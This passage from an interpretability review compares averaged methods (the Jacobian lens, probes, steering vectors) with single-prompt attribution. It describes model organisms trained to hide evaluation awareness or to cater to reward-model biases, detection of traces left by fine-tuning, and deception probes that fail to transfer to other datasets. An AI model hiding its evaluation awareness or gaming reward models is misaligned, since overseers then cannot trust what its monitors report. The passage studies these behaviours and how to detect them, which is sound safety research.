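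Under these assumptions, which hold only roughly, a researcher can learn what a direction does on average just by recording activations. Yan and colleagues derive the same link for the whole Jacobian. If activations are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the output. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from nonlinearity and non-normality both shrank in layers closer to the output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations are far from normal, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

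The template lens has similarly mixed results. In a transcript about blackmail, it gave "blackmail" where the J-lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext". Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". The template lens was about equally successful for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens's success fell sharply with length. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers. A correlation between an activation and the next word doesn't show whether the model has already computed a concept or is about to compute it.

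### When every prompt shows an effect and the average shows none

An average Jacobian may look like none of the Jacobians that went into it. Take a one-dimensional model

$$f(h, c) = c \cdot h$$

where the context $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $c$, so in every context a change in $h$ has an effect of size one. The average derivative is zero, and an averaged lens would report that $h$ has no effect on the output. Here a single prompt reveals the effect and the average conceals it.

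Averaging can also erase differences between directions when no signs change. Suppose the Jacobian multiplies two directions by 1 and 0.1 in one context, and by 0.1 and 1 in another. Each Jacobian scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average multiplies both by 0.55. Ostrow and colleagues prove a version of this result for many directions. They also computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, on text ranging from poems to Python code, and in their plots the average lies apart from the individual matrices.

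To work out which directions do survive, let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to another $\tau$ tokens later, and let $G_c$ be its average over $\tau$. The lens is $J = \mathbb{E}_c\,G_c$. For an input direction $v$ of length 1, Ostrow and colleagues define

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K(c,\tau)\,v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c\,v\rVert}{a(v)}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert J v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c\,v\rVert}$$

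The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, as it might for a document's topic but not for a word's part of speech. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high if a change along $v$ has the same effect in different contexts. When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel:

$$\lVert J v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

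The lens therefore responds most to directions with a large product, and a direction with a large effect disappears if either coherence is zero. In the example of $f(h,c) = c \cdot h$, the magnitude is 1 and the context coherence is 0. If $c$ were $+1$ in 60% of contexts and $-1$ in the rest, the coherence would be 0.2. At 95%, it would be 0.9, even though the direction would have the opposite effect in one context in twenty.

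None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along $v$, so a direction can dominate the lens while explaining almost none of the variance. This fits the swap experiment, where a small share of each concept vector accounted for nearly all of that vector's effect on naming.

To test the theory on real models, Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses on Wikipedia articles and measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. The lens directions were more coherent than random ones in all four models, and all three factors declined from the strongest lens directions to the weakest. These results partly follow from how the lens selects directions, but they also show that the coherence carries over to other kinds of text. The test covered only one layer per model.

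They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with three hidden variables. An extra signal in the text indicated whether each variable was flipped. One variable never flipped, one flipped an eighth of the time, and one flipped half the time. The lens ranked them in that order, as predicted. But the variable that flipped half the time had a context coherence well above zero in the trained transformers. Perhaps the network used the signal to undo the flip early on and stored the result in a form that meant the same in every context.

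If large models do this too, complete cancellation may be uncommon in their later layers. But they don't always do it, since the steering vector in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment reversed its effect after the conversation about chakras. An average over both contexts would hide this kind of reversal.

### GPT-2, early layers and automatic behaviour

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it roughly tied in 1 of 23 layers and did worse in the rest. In the tied layer, the right token's median rank was 221 with the J-lens and 220 with the logit lens. The first J-lens used only 30 sequences, but increasing this to 150 on GPT-2 small changed little.

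The main test was whether each lens recovered the model's own next-token prediction. The J-lens did worst of the three, as it does in Sonnet 4.5, so this part of the result matches Anthropic's. It also did worse on a second test, closer to the lens's purpose, which used tokens up to five positions ahead. Neither test measured whether the lenses recover hidden intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The experiment therefore shows that the J-lens is a poor predictor in small models, but not whether it can recover their intermediate steps.

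Excluding the first 32 positions of each sequence from the average improved the typical rank of the right token in early layers from 8,320 to 408. A few unusual positions had apparently distorted the average, although correcting this didn't change which lens performed best.

Even in large models, J-lens readouts are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that the lens misses at least some concepts. Its modified lens produced far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and sometimes found concepts that the J-lens never did.

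Some computation seems to bypass the lens directions altogether, which is a more serious limit for safety work. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions as it read the same passage. The model evidently used the grammatical information both times. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become equally automatic if training reinforced it enough, so a clean readout doesn't show that a model is safe.

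In a related experiment, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using 22 J-lens readouts, ten linear probes and a model trained to answer questions about activations, but none did so reliably. All of these tools were built on the original model, which may have put the tools at a disadvantage. Because the linear probes and the question-answering model also failed, the problem doesn't seem to be specific to averaged Jacobians.

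The lens did better on a model that Anthropic had trained to cater to the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The lens's readouts included the words "reward" and "bias" even on prompts where the model's behaviour looked ordinary. The review calls this very impressive, but cautions that such training can make a model represent its narrow training topic all the time. If so, the topic would be easy to find with a much simpler average.

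### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used such an average. They took models that had undergone fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow topic, and ran each one and its original version on the same 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

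$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\big]$$

The researchers translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words and also used it as a steering vector. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about a cake-baking method. Another model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, and its vector translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

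To measure how informative the vectors were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general topic or aim for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it had the vectors but no prompts. An agent without the vectors did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

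Averaging works best when the shift is constant, because the changes on different texts then differ only by random scatter, as in the earlier noise model. If the scatter is typically ten times as long as the shift, the change on one text has a cosine of about 0.1 with the shift, while the average over 10,000 texts has a cosine of about 0.995. Both models read the same texts, so differences between contexts cancel and unequal samples can't confound the comparison. The texts are unrelated to the training topic, so any trace of that topic in the average must come from the model.

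A causal test supports the idea that the shift is a form of overfitting. In three models, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value in the original model. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data worse. Two predicted ordinary text better than before, while the third predicted it slightly worse, by about as much as when control directions were used. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can apparently reduce its training errors by representing cakes everywhere, even where this makes its predictions worse.

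More varied training weakens the trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it substantially, and when the data contained equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

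The method therefore works on models that carry their training topic into every context. If fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour only in response to a rare trigger, and that trigger appeared in one of 10,000 sampled texts, averaging would reduce the change to a ten-thousandth of its original strength.

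## What does attribution on a single prompt show that an average cannot?

Attribution on a single prompt can show which words and intermediate steps led a model to a particular answer. An averaged direction can show that a concept is active on that prompt, but not what activated it or what the model then used it for. Single-prompt results are noisier, though, and it is hard to tell how far they apply to other prompts.

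### Patching and gradients

The most direct method is activation patching, which changes one component's activation and measures the effect on the output. The researcher needs a second, corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the example of "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. Let $M$ be a score for the output, such as the total logit of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from the second, and records

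$$\text{effect} = M(a') - M(a)$$

This takes a separate run for every component, which quickly becomes expensive. Even the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 connections between components, as Wu and Barez (2025) note in *Query Circuits*. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect from the gradient:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) give this estimate for every component at once. If $a'$ is zero, the estimate is the negative of the gradient times the activation.

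However, a gradient only describes small changes. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates the resulting problem, called saturation, with the function $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises $F$ from 0 to 1. But $F$ stops rising at $x = 1$, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and gradient times input attributes none of the change to $x$.

Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoid it by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

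$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct change. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Inside a model, an activation rarely changes at a constant rate as the input moves along this line, but integrated gradients give every step equal weight. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead use conductance, which weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves:

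$$\sum_{k} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the activation at that step. If several branches of a computation simply add up, conductance provably ranks them in the same order as patching would, whereas integrated gradients can get the order wrong.

*AtP* (2024) shows that attribution patching can miss an important component because attention is saturated, as in the example above, or because the component's positive and negative effects cancel, leaving an estimate near zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags unreliable estimates and corrects them with a second-order term, which accounts for curvature. But curvature at one point isn't always enough. At $x = 2$ in the example, $F$ is flat, so its slope and curvature are both zero.

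### Jacobian Scopes

To find out which input words mattered, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the Jacobian for a single prompt. Let $x_t$ be the input vector of token $t$ and $y$ the final activation from which the model predicts the next token. The influence of token $t$ is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

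The vector $v$ determines what the score explains. If $v$ is the output matrix's row for a word, the score explains that word's logit. The other two versions explain the whole distribution over next tokens and the model's confidence.

In one example, Llama-3.2 1B's logit for "truthful" depended most on the word "deceive" in the instructions. In another, its prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on "Columbia". An averaged honesty or politics direction could have detected these concepts but would not have identified the words that caused the predictions. Because influence is measured as a length, it doesn't show whether a word made the prediction more or less likely.

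To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. On passages from the LAMBADA dataset, with Llama-3.2 3B, the average fall was:

| How the tokens were ranked | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 |
| Input times gradient | 1.12 |
| Jacobian Scopes, three versions | 1.16–1.17 |

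Integrated gradients did worse than the simpler methods, so accounting for the whole change in output doesn't guarantee the best ranking of causes. The Scopes need only one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in one example, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Like other gradient methods, they describe only the effects of small changes around one input.

### Exact on one input

The detached Jacobian seems to avoid the problem of approximation altogether. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, a paper also published as *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, runs a model on one prompt and holds some quantities fixed at the values they take there. These are the attention weights, the denominators in the normalisation steps and the nonlinear part of each activation function. What remains is linear, so the final activation equals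 a sum of matrices times the input vectors:

$$y^* = \sum_{i} J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

In six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the relative error was about one in a million at standard numerical precision. The matrices also contain interpretable information. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main output directions corresponded to words about bridges and local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge, which the prompt doesn't name.

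An activation function shows why this exactness doesn't extend to other inputs. Take $\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, where sigmoid is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, and freezing it at that value gives the function $0.88x$, which has the correct output there, 1.76. At $x = -2$ the frozen function gives −1.76, but the true output is −0.24. It is also wrong for tiny changes around $x = 2$, because its slope is 0.88 and the true slope is 1.09. Golden notes that the reconstruction fails even close to the original input, and that each new sequence needs its own matrices.

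Reproducing a model's output exactly on one input is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. For any nonzero input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top / \lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly, however the model computed $y$. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it is derived from the model's own computation. But it treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

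### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph traces the steps between the input and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in four steps:

1. They train a replacement for the MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token position separately. The replacement resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP layers' output, and one feature can contribute to several layers.
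2. They run the original model on one prompt and freeze its attention weights and normalisation. Wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove the weakest features and connections, then group related features by hand. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

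The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. This is again gradient times activation. Because everything between the two features is frozen, the relationship is linear and saturation can't distort it. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

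### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with a dictionary of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could produce this answer by first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

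In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. Both paths lead to features for saying "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the two-step path and a shortcut operate at the same time.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by pushing groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

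In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model can use the state to find the capital, but not how much the original answer depended on that path, since a strong enough intervention could override the shortcut.

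An averaged method can find hidden steps too, as the J-lens did with "Mars". The graph also shows how the steps connect on this prompt and which part of a feature's meaning matters here. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question.

A concept can also be active in every context and still contribute little to a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to cater to the biases of reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly in the attribution graph. Ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, contributed more and seem to have acquired a direct link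 to chocolate during training. Yet suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so even a weak contribution can determine the answer.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Freezing attention can leave out the most interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose option B but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

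In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of earlier contributions to each attention head whose removal would stop the head attending to a given token. Using this method on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, they found a path that matched "state" with "containing", then "containing" with "Dallas". However, on a different task, a judge model could reliably describe only 31% of the signals they found in Gemma.

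Graphs also leave error terms unexplained. When a user asked Haiku in scrambled spelling for password-stealing malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. By default, graphs omit inactive features too, although a model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

The replacement may also work differently from the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement without error terms predicted the same next token on only 50% of test prompts. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Changes made in the replacement and the original had similar effects one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the effects grew increasingly different in later layers.

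Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, they can usually understand a graph within one to two hours. They call their published cases a biased sample. To reduce the risk of fooling themselves, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions.

That precaution makes the account of each chosen prompt more credible, but the prompts may still be unrepresentative. Suppose a model answers half of all two-step questions by reasoning and half from memory, and only the reasoned answers give readable graphs. Every readable graph would then show two-step reasoning. To find out how common the mechanism is, a researcher would need to report the failures too, or test the same intervention on a random sample of questions.

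### Do different prompts use different circuits?

Attribution can also show how much a model's computation varies between prompts. Researchers usually study this with circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour while everything else keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt. The standard method scores every connection on many prompts, averages the scores over the task, and keeps the highest-scoring connections, so it is also a form of context-averaging, applied to effects instead of activations.

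*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits for individual prompts with the circuit for the whole task, using five models and six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. Each prompt's circuit contained the 10% of units with the highest scores, and the task circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of those circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

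An average over prompts can show which large components a model uses, but it misses nearly all of the neurons involved in a particular answer. The large components also reveal little about the task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuit also depends on the attribution method. Two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, which is lower than the average overlap of 0.56 between one method's circuits for different tasks.

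Wording can change a circuit even when the task stays the same. In GPT-2 Small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits for choosing singular or plural verbs fell into two groups according to the prompt template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, a change based on another prompt's circuit was expected to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. Averaged steering vectors can similarly have the opposite of their intended effect on some inputs, which are called anti-steerable.

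A model may use the same components differently on different prompts. Franco and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the model should answer "Mary". In GPT-2, the circuits formed clusters that depended on the order of the names, and the same heads received different information in different clusters. Across four languages, the model reused components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The 88.6% figure may therefore overstate how similar the computations are.

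### One circuit from two mechanisms

An average can combine separate mechanisms without any loss of accuracy that would give this away. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers:

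$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_C - M'}{M - M'}$$

Here $M_C$ is the output score with only the circuit intact, $M$ is the full model's score, and $M'$ is the score with the corrupted prompt. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
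| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. But it shared 15% of its connections only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit, so it contained parts of two mechanisms that a researcher could easily mistake for one.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of a single task, such as sentences with two people or three. Of 136 pairs of variants, there were 43 in which each variant's circuit also worked on the other, 86 in which only one of the circuits did, and 7 in which neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit does, one mechanism may include the other.

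Tests like these are more informative than overlap, because circuits that look different can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying tokens from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure but worked on one another's prompts, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a common core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers suggest that a model often has several redundant routes, and that which one the search method finds is somewhat arbitrary. As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected a difference.

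Changing how common a token is probably affects the computation less than changing the template does, so this result doesn't contradict the others. But it weakens the conclusions that Wu, Tonin and Cevher draw mainly from overlap. Some components also appear to stay the same across quite different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies task-specific attention heads, and on average 73% of them were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

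### When the average explains a prompt better

A circuit found from a single prompt can perform worse than one found from averaged scores, because single-prompt scores are noisy. Wu and Barez compared the two on sentences like the one about Mary and John, keeping 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections. Single-prompt circuits recovered, on average, less than 50% of the model's performance on their own prompts, while the averaged circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset. A connection can score high on one prompt by chance, and averaging reduces the effect of such scores. In one case, the circuit from a prompt failed on that prompt, while circuits from its paraphrases succeeded.

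The problem was worse on harder questions. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the standard method needed about a quarter of all connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to beat a random choice. When Wu and Barez generated several candidate circuits for each question and kept the best, 1.3% of connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question. Small circuits for single questions therefore exist, but a researcher may not find them in one attempt.

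The faithfulness score is unstable on single prompts because it divides by the difference between the model's scores on the original and corrupted prompts, which can be very small. For one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. By the faithfulness score, the circuit recovered more than twice the model's behaviour, although its own score differed from the model's by only 0.14. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that extremely poor faithfulness scores usually result from this small difference and don't mean the circuit has missed something important.

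### The four approaches compared

The table doesn't count the work of preparation, such as collecting examples, averaging Jacobians or training a dictionary. Attribution graphs also depend on averaging, because researchers train and label the features using text from many contexts.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes is constant across contexts | What it misses | Cost per new prompt |
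|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probe | How strongly a concept is present | The concept's direction and, with a fixed threshold, the baseline score | Rare or reversed modes, and what activated the concept | One run and a dot product for each token |
| Averaged steering vector | The average change in activations that accompanies a concept | The effect of adding that change | Inputs that need a different or opposite change | One run with the vector added |
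| J-lens | The average effect of an activation on the words the model may say | That effect | Effects that reverse between contexts, processing that bypasses words, and connections between concepts | One run and a matrix multiplication for each activation |
| Per-instance attribution | The causes of one output | Nothing for gradients and patching; the meaning of features for graphs | How common the mechanism is and, with frozen attention, why the model attends where it does | One backward pass for gradients, one run per component for patching, and often one to two hours of reading for a graph |

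## How can one tell that an average is hiding something, and what repairs it?

A few simple calculations on the difference vectors that go into an average can reveal many of the modes it hides, before anyone tests a probe or steers a model. Researchers have also developed several repairs, but most require some knowledge of the contexts in advance, and none can recover a mode that never appears in the sample.

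### Five checks on ten difference vectors

Suppose a researcher wants a fear direction and has ten pairs of texts: four from stories, four from news reports and two from users' messages. Each pair gives one difference vector, which the researcher rescales to length 1. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the steps:

| Context | Difference vectors |
|---|---|
| Stories | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) |
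| News | (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) |
| Messages | (−0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) |

The researcher should first report the spread of the vectors as well as their mean. The mean is (0.56, 0.20), and its average cosine with the individual vectors is 0.59. Eight of the cosines lie between 0.55 and 0.96, but the other two are −0.30 and −0.55, so two vectors point away from the mean, which the average alone would not show.

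The next step is to compare variation within and between contexts. This table gives the average cosine between different vectors:

| | Stories | News | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.63 |
| News | | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| Messages | | | 0.96 |

Story vectors are about as similar to news vectors as they are to one another, so these two contexts can share a direction, but messages cannot share it with them. The average cosine is 0.72 within contexts and 0.10 between them. Concept granularity is based on a similar comparison. If the context labels were unrelated to the vectors, a gap this large would arise in at most 1 of 45 random assignments of the labels.

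Random scatter lowers cosines within contexts as well as between them, so the researcher can correct for it. If the errors in different vectors are independent, the cosine between the true directions of contexts A and B is approximately

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) \approx \frac{b_{AB}}{\sqrt{w_A\, w_B}}$$

where $b_{AB}$ is the average cosine between the two contexts and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the averages within them. For stories and messages this gives −0.74. For stories and news it gives 1.09, which is impossible for a cosine and reflects the tiny sample. In real data, some of the variation between contexts does seem to belong to the concept: Robertson and colleagues found that the concepts whose directions depended most on the question were similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87.

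The researcher then computes the mean from all contexts but one and tests it on the one left out. A vector $v$ ranks a pair correctly if it gives the text with the concept a higher score, that is, if $v^\top \Delta > 0$ for the pair's difference $\Delta$. The mean ranks all four story pairs correctly when stories are left out and all four news pairs correctly when news is left out, but it gets both message pairs wrong when messages are left out.

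A random split would usually not reveal such a failure, because every context would supply both training and test examples. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports an example from five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes' mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 across 30 tests on other datasets. Each probe was trained on a single dataset, so this test is harsher than training on many contexts and holding one out.

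Context labels may not match the model's modes, so the researcher should also cluster the differences without the labels. The total squared distance from each vector to its cluster's mean is 6.46 with one cluster, 1.87 with two and 0.52 with three. Two clusters separate the messages from everything else. Three clusters also split the stories and news by their second coordinate, so each of the two resulting clusters contains both stories and news.

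More clusters always allow a smaller distance, so the drop from 1.87 to 0.52 isn't evidence of a third mode. Testing each cluster's mean on the other clusters' pairs is more useful. The mean of the stories and news ranks both message pairs wrongly, and the mean of the messages ranks all eight other pairs wrongly. But when the stories and news are split in two, the mean of each half ranks the other half's pairs correctly, so splitting them doesn't improve a detector.

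Finally, the researcher should report the score for the worst context alongside the pooled score. The mean of all ten vectors ranks 80% of pairs correctly but gets both message pairs wrong. Two pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, because a vector with 78% accuracy on messages would still get both wrong 5% of the time. If the mean vector got 20 out of 20 message pairs wrong, the researcher could rule out accuracy above about 14% on messages.

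These checks use differences, in which the baselines cancel. A fixed threshold depends on the baselines, so anyone who plans to use one should also compare the scores of texts without the concept across contexts.

### A shared direction plus one for each context

If the checks show that contexts differ, one option is to estimate what they share and what is specific to each. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, do this with a method called CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction). For an activation $h$ from context $z$, the probe's score is

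$$c = w_0^\top h + w_z^\top h + b$$

Here $w_0$ is the shared direction and $w_z$ is a direction specific to context $z$. The two are at right angles, and each has length 1. Training fits them together and can include a penalty for the shared direction working much better in some contexts than in others. When a new input's context is unknown, a researcher can use $w_0$ alone.

The main tests covered grammatical number, refusal of harmful prompts, and toxicity. For the first two, the researchers made the context almost predict the label. In the grammar task, for example, 95% of plural subjects in the training data came with a relative clause, compared with 5% of singular ones. By the earlier formula for the confound, 90% of the gap between the two baselines then enters the difference in means. The researchers reversed this pattern in the hardest test, with these accuracies:

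| Task and model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared only | CARE, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 6.0% | 19.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Grammar, Ministral 3B | 6.0% | 7.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
| Refusal, Gemma 2B | 44.0% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5 7B (layer 15) | 22.7% | 37.2% | 51.5% | 47.3% |

One of the two versions of CARE was the best probe in 28 of 30 settings, by a statistically significant margin. But the version that combines the shared and context-specific directions sometimes did no better than the ordinary difference in means, even when given the correct context for every test example. Evidently, the context-specific direction can pick up the false pattern that the shared direction leaves out.

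The shared direction also transferred to new data. On WildGuard, a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts, it reached 79.7% in Gemma 2B, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. In Qwen its advantage was only about three points. The ordinary difference in means did much better at steering than as a probe. It had the strongest effect in 11 of the 30 steering settings, and CARE had the strongest in the other 19.

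It is less clear that the context labels explain CARE's success. Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped half of the labels in the grammar task, so that the labels carried no information. The shared direction's accuracy on the reversed test still stayed at about 75% in Ministral and rose from 83.5% to 88.0% in GPT-2. Some other part of the training, perhaps the fixed length of the vectors, must account for much of CARE's advantage over logistic regression on this task. The comparison also omits a simple alternative that uses the same labels, which is to take the difference in means within each context and then average these differences. This cancels the baselines exactly, although some contexts would have only about 15 examples of one class.

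The best evidence for context-specific directions comes from artificial concepts that the researchers added to real GPT-2 activations. When the concept had conflicting directions in two contexts, the best single direction was right 57.7% of the time, while CARE with both parts was right 92% to 96%. Swapping the two context-specific directions greatly reduced accuracy in this case, but made almost no difference when the concept had only a shared direction. A researcher can run the same swap on real data to test whether the context-specific parts matter.

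### Restricting what a probe can use

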